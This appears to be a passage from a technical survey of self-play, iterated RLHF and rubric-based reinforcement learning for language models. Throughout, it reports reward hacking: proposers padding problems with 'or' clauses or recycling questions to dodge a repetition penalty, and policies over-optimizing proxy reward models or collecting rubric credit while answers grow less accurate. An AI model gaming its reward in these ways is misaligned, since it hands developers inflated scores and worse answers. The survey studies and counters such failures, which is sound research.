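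$T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of training examples per round. $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top answer and its closest rival, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives to its top answer on any prompt in any round. $\kappa_0$ measures the initial model's uncertainty by averaging the reciprocal of its top answer's probability. It can be very large for long answers. A model that is 95 percent sure of each of 100 tokens gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.6 percent, which makes $\kappa_0$ about 169.

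Fu and colleagues emphasize that the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. They also prove that, in the worst case, a single round fails on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. But their conclusion about repetition is stronger than the bound supports. Because $c$ covers all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the shrinking term can't be larger than the term that doesn't shrink. More rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half, and a very uncertain initial model still makes the bound loose through $c$.

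The theory fits the observed stall. As a model grows confident in one answer, its samples become nearly identical, leaving little to compare. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the judge follows written instructions and can sometimes prefer an answer to which the model assigns low probability. This gives ordinary training a chance to correct the model's mistakes, which the simplified version lacks.

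### Models that set their own problems

A model can also generate new problems for itself. In these methods, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The two usually start as copies of the same model, and the proposer earns reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) compares the reward formulas of several such systems. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of $1-p$, or zero if the solver always fails. R-Zero gives $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetitive questions that the table omits.

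| Solver's successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer's reward for a given problem changes as the solver learns. Under Absolute Zero's rule, a problem the solver gets right once in eight tries earns the proposer 0.875. When the solver gets it right seven times out of eight, the same problem earns 0.125, so the proposer has to find a harder one.

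The systems also differ in how they check answers. Absolute Zero sets coding tasks and checks answers by running the code, which is an absolute standard. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so the solver is rewarded for agreeing with itself. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the most common one. Both difficult questions and badly worded ones can produce that much disagreement.

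### The collapse into complicated problems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a proposer and a solver for much longer than earlier projects had. The two were trained on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The goal was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems, ranging from grade-school to undergraduate mathematics. The proposer and solver both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs.

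In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer writes a related but simpler problem for every target the solver hasn't yet solved, and the solver tries each of the two problems eight times. The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is $1-p$, set to zero for problems the solver never solves and for the easiest 30 percent in the batch. The second is a score from a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that rates how relevant the new problem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated.

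When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer learned to write artificially complicated problems. After about 4 million generated outputs, the number of problems the solver could learn from rose sharply, but the solver didn't solve more targets as a result. More than 80 percent of the new problems required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets. The problems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Joining statements with "or" is presumably an easy way to adjust a problem's difficulty without making it useful. With the guide, the problems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets.

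Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets leveled off and never solved 1,346 of them. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10 percent of these after 8 million outputs. From curves fitted to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimate that its final solve rate would be 7 percent higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. They also tested several reduced versions:

- **No guide:** the estimated final solve rate was 65.5 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the full method.
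- **A frozen proposer:** this did worse than removing the guide but better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen proposer could write.
- **No guide and no targets:** a proposer rewarded only for difficulty, without seeing the unsolved targets, gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that most of the benefit came from showing the proposer the unsolved targets. The guide added 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fitted curves. But the full method was ahead throughout training, and the guide might matter more in a longer run because the collapse set in late. The guide also includes some human judgment, since the researchers read problems from a long trial run and revised its instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

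After about 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each problem, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer. The solve rate includes the problems used in training, so it measures how many of these targets the method can solve, not how well the solver does on new ones.

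The solver can also stall self-play. When it was trained with CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, its answers quickly lost their variety, and it then solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer earned no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

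### A little human data and a longer memory

R-Zero, which has no target problems or outside checker, deteriorates sooner. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of its questions, measured by distinct pairs of neighboring words, fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps. The measure then recovered, but only because the questions had become very long. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to length rather than deeper reasoning.

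Their method, R-Few, stabilizes the loop with a small amount of human data. The proposer receives zero to five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, all of medium difficulty. With R-Few, question length and variety stayed stable. The table shows average scores on nine math and general reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base.

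| Training | Human examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | about 2,300 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | about 11,600 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 56.0 |

R-Few matched General-Reasoner while using a twentieth of the data collection that General-Reasoner was trained on. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Few scored lower, at 50.7 against 54.3. Some of its gain over R-Zero may also come from the solver learning directly from the human examples. The researchers didn't test a solver trained on those examples alone, so they can't rule this out.

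*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) traces R-Zero's decline to its repetition penalty, which compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. The proposer can avoid this penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story around a familiar calculation. For example, it can turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels, so the solver practices the same skill. As training continued, the penalty fell while both kinds of repetition rose.

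R-Diverse stores questions from all earlier rounds and penalizes the proposer for new ones that resemble them. It compares the skills that questions require by having another model translate each question into a short program, then measuring how similar the programs are. Stored questions also make up 30 percent of the solver's training data to help it retain what it has learned, much as OpenAI Five kept playing its old versions.

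R-Zero typically peaked after about three rounds, while R-Diverse was still improving after five. On seven math benchmarks, R-Diverse raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 52.6, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. With training limited to three rounds, R-Diverse scored 50.7, so about half of its lead came from the later rounds.

Five rounds is still a short test compared with the 200 that Bailey and colleagues ran. They doubt their frozen guide would be good enough for the hardest problems, because which practice problems are useful changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide too, by rewarding it for recognizing the practice problems that soon led to a solved target problem.

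## Reward models and rubrics updated as the policy changes

A frozen judge, like the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play, becomes less useful as the policy it judges changes. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs drift from the data the reward model was trained on. A rubric may become less useful because the policy learns to satisfy every item, so that all its answers earn the same reward, or because the policy learns to get credit without answering well.

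Several research teams have therefore deliberately updated the judge during training to keep it accurate or demanding. In self-rewarding training, by contrast, the judge changes because it is the policy itself.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Iterated RLHF repeats the RLHF procedure several times. In each round, the latest policy writes new pairs of answers, labelers compare them, and the developer trains a new reward model, then trains the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds using the gold-and-proxy design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for the labelers and compared answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Most of the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Every 300 training steps, the researchers measured the policy's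 gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In later rounds, policies that restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold score at that divergence. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains flattened after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth round.

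The researchers compared three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds did best |
| Reward given to the policy | Latest reward model, mean or minimum score of all models so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
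| Policy at the start of a round | Initial policy, latest policy, or a blend of last round's start and finish | Initial policy was most robust |

A reward model trained on all rounds benefits from more data, with four times as many comparisons by the fourth round. But a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number, so fresh outputs help even without more data.

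Restarting from the initial policy worked because over-optimized policies were hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had lost variety, so the new reward model had little to learn from. Blending steadily improved average results but couldn't fix the worst runs either.

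Restarting each round discards what the policy has learned, so total progress can't exceed what one round of training achieves with the best available reward model. Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending would catch up over more rounds, and it improved considerably with a larger reward model.

### How a rubric wears out

A rubric is a list of criteria for answering a particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model acting as judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually

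$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. Negative weights penalize faults.

A rubric can't list everything that matters. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that meets this criterion earns full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

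In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions using fixed rubrics, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At each checkpoint, they measured how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three models in a panel of leading models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

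A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, the models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent went to correctness or to things the answer should avoid. The trained model met fewer than half of the presence criteria, so the rubric did harm long before the policy had met all of them.

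The training reward gave no warning, since it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different stopping signal. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy finds those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big] \text{ per token}.$$

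This gap is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would when shown it. The gap tracked the panel's rubric scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, it stopped closing partway through training, as a stopping signal should. With the strong judge, it kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can therefore show when the policy stops learning the rubric, but not whether learning the rubric still improves its responses.

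### Adding criteria during training

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write some criteria for each question, and these stay in place throughout. More criteria come and go during training:

1. The policy answers the question several times.
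2. A language model reads all the answers, the sources they found and the existing criteria, and writes new criteria. Positive ones cover strengths or facts that the rubric lacks. Negative ones cover bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise citation scores.
3. A judge scores the answers on these criteria, and the trainer updates the policy with a version of GRPO.
4. The trainer drops any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps only the top few.

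The trainer thus favors pass-or-fail criteria that the current policy meets about half the time and retires those it has mastered. Retiring them has little effect at first, because a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO subtracts that amount. If some answers later fail a retired criterion, the model can write it again.

But a large spread doesn't make a criterion important. A group of answers might split as evenly on whether they use bullet points as on whether they are correct, so the method relies on the language model to propose only important criteria.

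Training with only the initial criteria gave an average score on three benchmarks up to 2 points lower than training that also added new criteria, and the gap widened over time. This difference is modest compared with the total gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6 in the full training run. The quality of the fixed criteria mattered about as much as adding new ones. In a shorter, 500-step test with no added criteria, search-based rubrics raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, rubrics written without searching raised it to 55.6, and one general rubric for all questions left it at 54.8.

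At every step of OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from a control policy, which is either the frozen initial policy or the policy from the previous step. The model turns differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, and the trainer adds these to the rubric for that step only.

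The paper's theoretical argument is a bound on how far the rubric can mislead an update. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the gradient under a complete rubric and $g$ the gradient under the current one, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\; \lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1 ,$$

where the last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight tightens the bound. The bound assumes that everything already in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the damage from adding a bad criterion.

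The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts. The rubric score in the table covers prompts held out from training and uses only human-written criteria.

| Criteria used in training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
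| Human-written, plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with initial policy | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Human-written criteria alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappears after adjusting for length. OnlineRubrics added another 8 or 9 points, of which 2 to 4 remain after the same adjustment. Comparing pairs of answers also worked better than reading single answers, although the two approaches had similar rubric scores. Whether the control was fixed or moving made little difference. A policy one update old is almost identical to the current one, so most of the differences found by comparing them are probably ordinary variation between samples.

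### Training the model that writes the rubric

In DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics, the model that writes the criteria doesn't itself learn. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train it alongside the policy. Both start from the same language model, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

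- how widely its scores spread across the answers
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles a fixed reference rubric
- how much answers improve on the reference rubric after the policy revises them using the new one

The last two parts tie the moving rubric to an absolute standard. The researchers also trained a version without a reference rubric, in which improvement is measured only by the rubric the writer has just produced. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. RaR-Medicine is another medical test, while MT-Bench and FollowBench test general conversation and instruction following.

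| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Imitation only (start of the runs below) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

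Without the reference, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but got worse on the other three tests. Ding and colleagues cite this version as evidence that co-evolution alone gives a sufficiently rich training signal. The losses on the other tests suggest that the signal also drifts, and Ding and colleagues report that the unanchored rubric writer moved toward safety-related criteria. They ran each experiment once, and some baselines were erratic. For example, their rerun of OnlineRubrics scored 8 percent on HealthBench Hard with the 4-billion-parameter model and 38 percent with the 8-billion-parameter one. Even an untrained rubric writer beat the fixed reference rubrics, so part of the gain does not come from updating.

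### When to stop training the policy and fix the rubric

Updating the rubric at every step may be wasteful when the rubric still works. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first studied training that alternates between policy and rubric on a fixed schedule. During the first 800 steps, 27 to 32 percent of groups had all eight answers earn the same reward, and by step 1,000 the share was 44 percent. Average benchmark performance rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

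Their method, RACE, lets the rewards decide when to switch. One 8-billion-parameter model plays both roles, while a smaller frozen model judges. During policy training, the trainer computes $f_t$, the share of groups whose rewards are both high and nearly equal, and smooths it:

$$\hat f_t = \alpha f_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat f_{t-1}.$$

When $\hat f_t$ reaches a threshold, policy training stops and rubric training begins. Rubric training stops when the average rubric reward over the latest window of steps is no longer sufficiently higher than the average over the previous window.

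This rule ends a single phase, while training as a whole ran for a set number of updates. Its thresholds adjust to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12, so reaching a threshold doesn't mean rewards have saturated to any particular degree. Policy phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second. Since the adjustment lengthens phases that fall below 25 steps, this drop probably means the policy was saturating its rubrics faster.

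When rewards in a group are nearly tied, the trainer checks whether the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they are all alike, it skips the group. If they vary, it treats the tie as a failure of the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for rubric training. A new rubric then earns the full reward if it scores the stored winner above the other answer by at least 0.05 or their original margin, whichever is larger.

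Both steps have a weakness. RACE picks the better answer using the same rubric that failed to separate them, so the new rubric may enlarge an accidental difference. Varied answers can also tie because they are equally good. GRPO with an exact checker would not update on such a tie, but RACE looks for a rubric that separates them.

RACE still worked on average. Its rubrics agreed somewhat better with known preferences than those from fixed alternation, scoring 49.2 against 46.0 on one benchmark. Its policy averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for the best fixed-schedule method. Replacing only RACE's switching rule with a fixed schedule also gave 71.3. Two other co-evolving methods scored 68.6 and 70.8, below the 71.0 from static rubrics written by GPT-4.1, so updating rubrics was not reliably better in itself.

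RACE's trigger would also miss the failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It fires only when rewards are high and nearly equal, but their policy was getting worse while still failing most of its criteria.

### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that updated rubrics adapt only to behavior the policy has already produced, so they look for flaws before training. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A separate judge, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision if the flawed answer loses credit and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row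 bring no accepted revision. The rubric then stays fixed throughout training.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the unrepaired ones and 74.0 percent for the best alternative. In one test, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7 percent. In reinforcement learning with three small models, the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

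The objection applies more to iterated RLHF than to DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics. In iterated RLHF, the policy can exploit a reward model for a whole round before the developer replaces it. DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics write new criteria from the sampled answers and then score those same answers, so they can penalize a flaw the first time it appears, before any update has reinforced it. This fails when every answer shares the flaw, because a penalty on all of them doesn't change how they compare. An attack before training could catch such a flaw.

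The attacker has to guess what the policy will do, though. Repairs to KataGo worked against known attacks but failed against new ones, and a rubric that withstands seven rounds with one attacker may still fail over thousands of policy updates. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with any that updates rubrics during training, and they describe the two approaches as complementary. A developer could start with a repaired rubric and keep adding to it during training.

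### Comparing scores from different dates

Suppose a policy meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria and scores 0.80. The trainer retires four criteria that the policy always meets and adds four new ones, of which it meets one. The same answers now score 0.50. When criteria change during training, reward can therefore fall while the policy holds steady or improves, and a flat reward curve doesn't show whether the policy is improving, steady or getting worse.

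Changing the rubric doesn't disturb the GRPO update, because GRPO compares only answers scored on the same rubric at the same time. But it makes raw scores less useful for detecting a uniform decline, since they reflect changes in both the policy and the standard. Retrained reward models have the same problem because each has its own arbitrary zero point. Wolf and colleagues had to standardize the scores of different reward models before comparing them.

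Developers can save old answers and rescore them with the new judge, or keep part of the rubric fixed and track its scores separately. All six studies of updated or repaired judges also used measures that stayed the same.

| Method | Held-out measure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Gold model's score on unseen instructions | The gold model also labeled the training comparisons |
| DR Tulu | Four benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics | Rubrics can share blind spots |
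| OnlineRubrics | Human-written criteria on new prompts, and public benchmarks | Training used the same kind of criteria |
| EvoRubrics | Two medical and two general benchmarks | The same model judged training and tests |
| RACE | Eight benchmarks in math, code, reasoning and knowledge | Little evidence about open-ended answers |
| RubricArmor | HealthBench Hard and three general benchmarks | Closely related models judged training and tests |

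Measures other than the training reward are needed because higher training reward did not always mean higher benchmark scores for DR Tulu. But three of the studies rely partly on HealthBench, where 76 percent of the rubric weight also rewards answers for containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on both HealthBench and their own rubrics, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. A model can therefore improve on HealthBench while its answers get worse overall, so it would be useful to add a comparison without any rubric.

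Two other projects test the measurements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar prompts, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from another family, and tracks the gap between the two scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in the judge. Knowing the bias lets them identify when the policy starts to exploit it and check whether an automatic detector that reads the training logs finds the same point.
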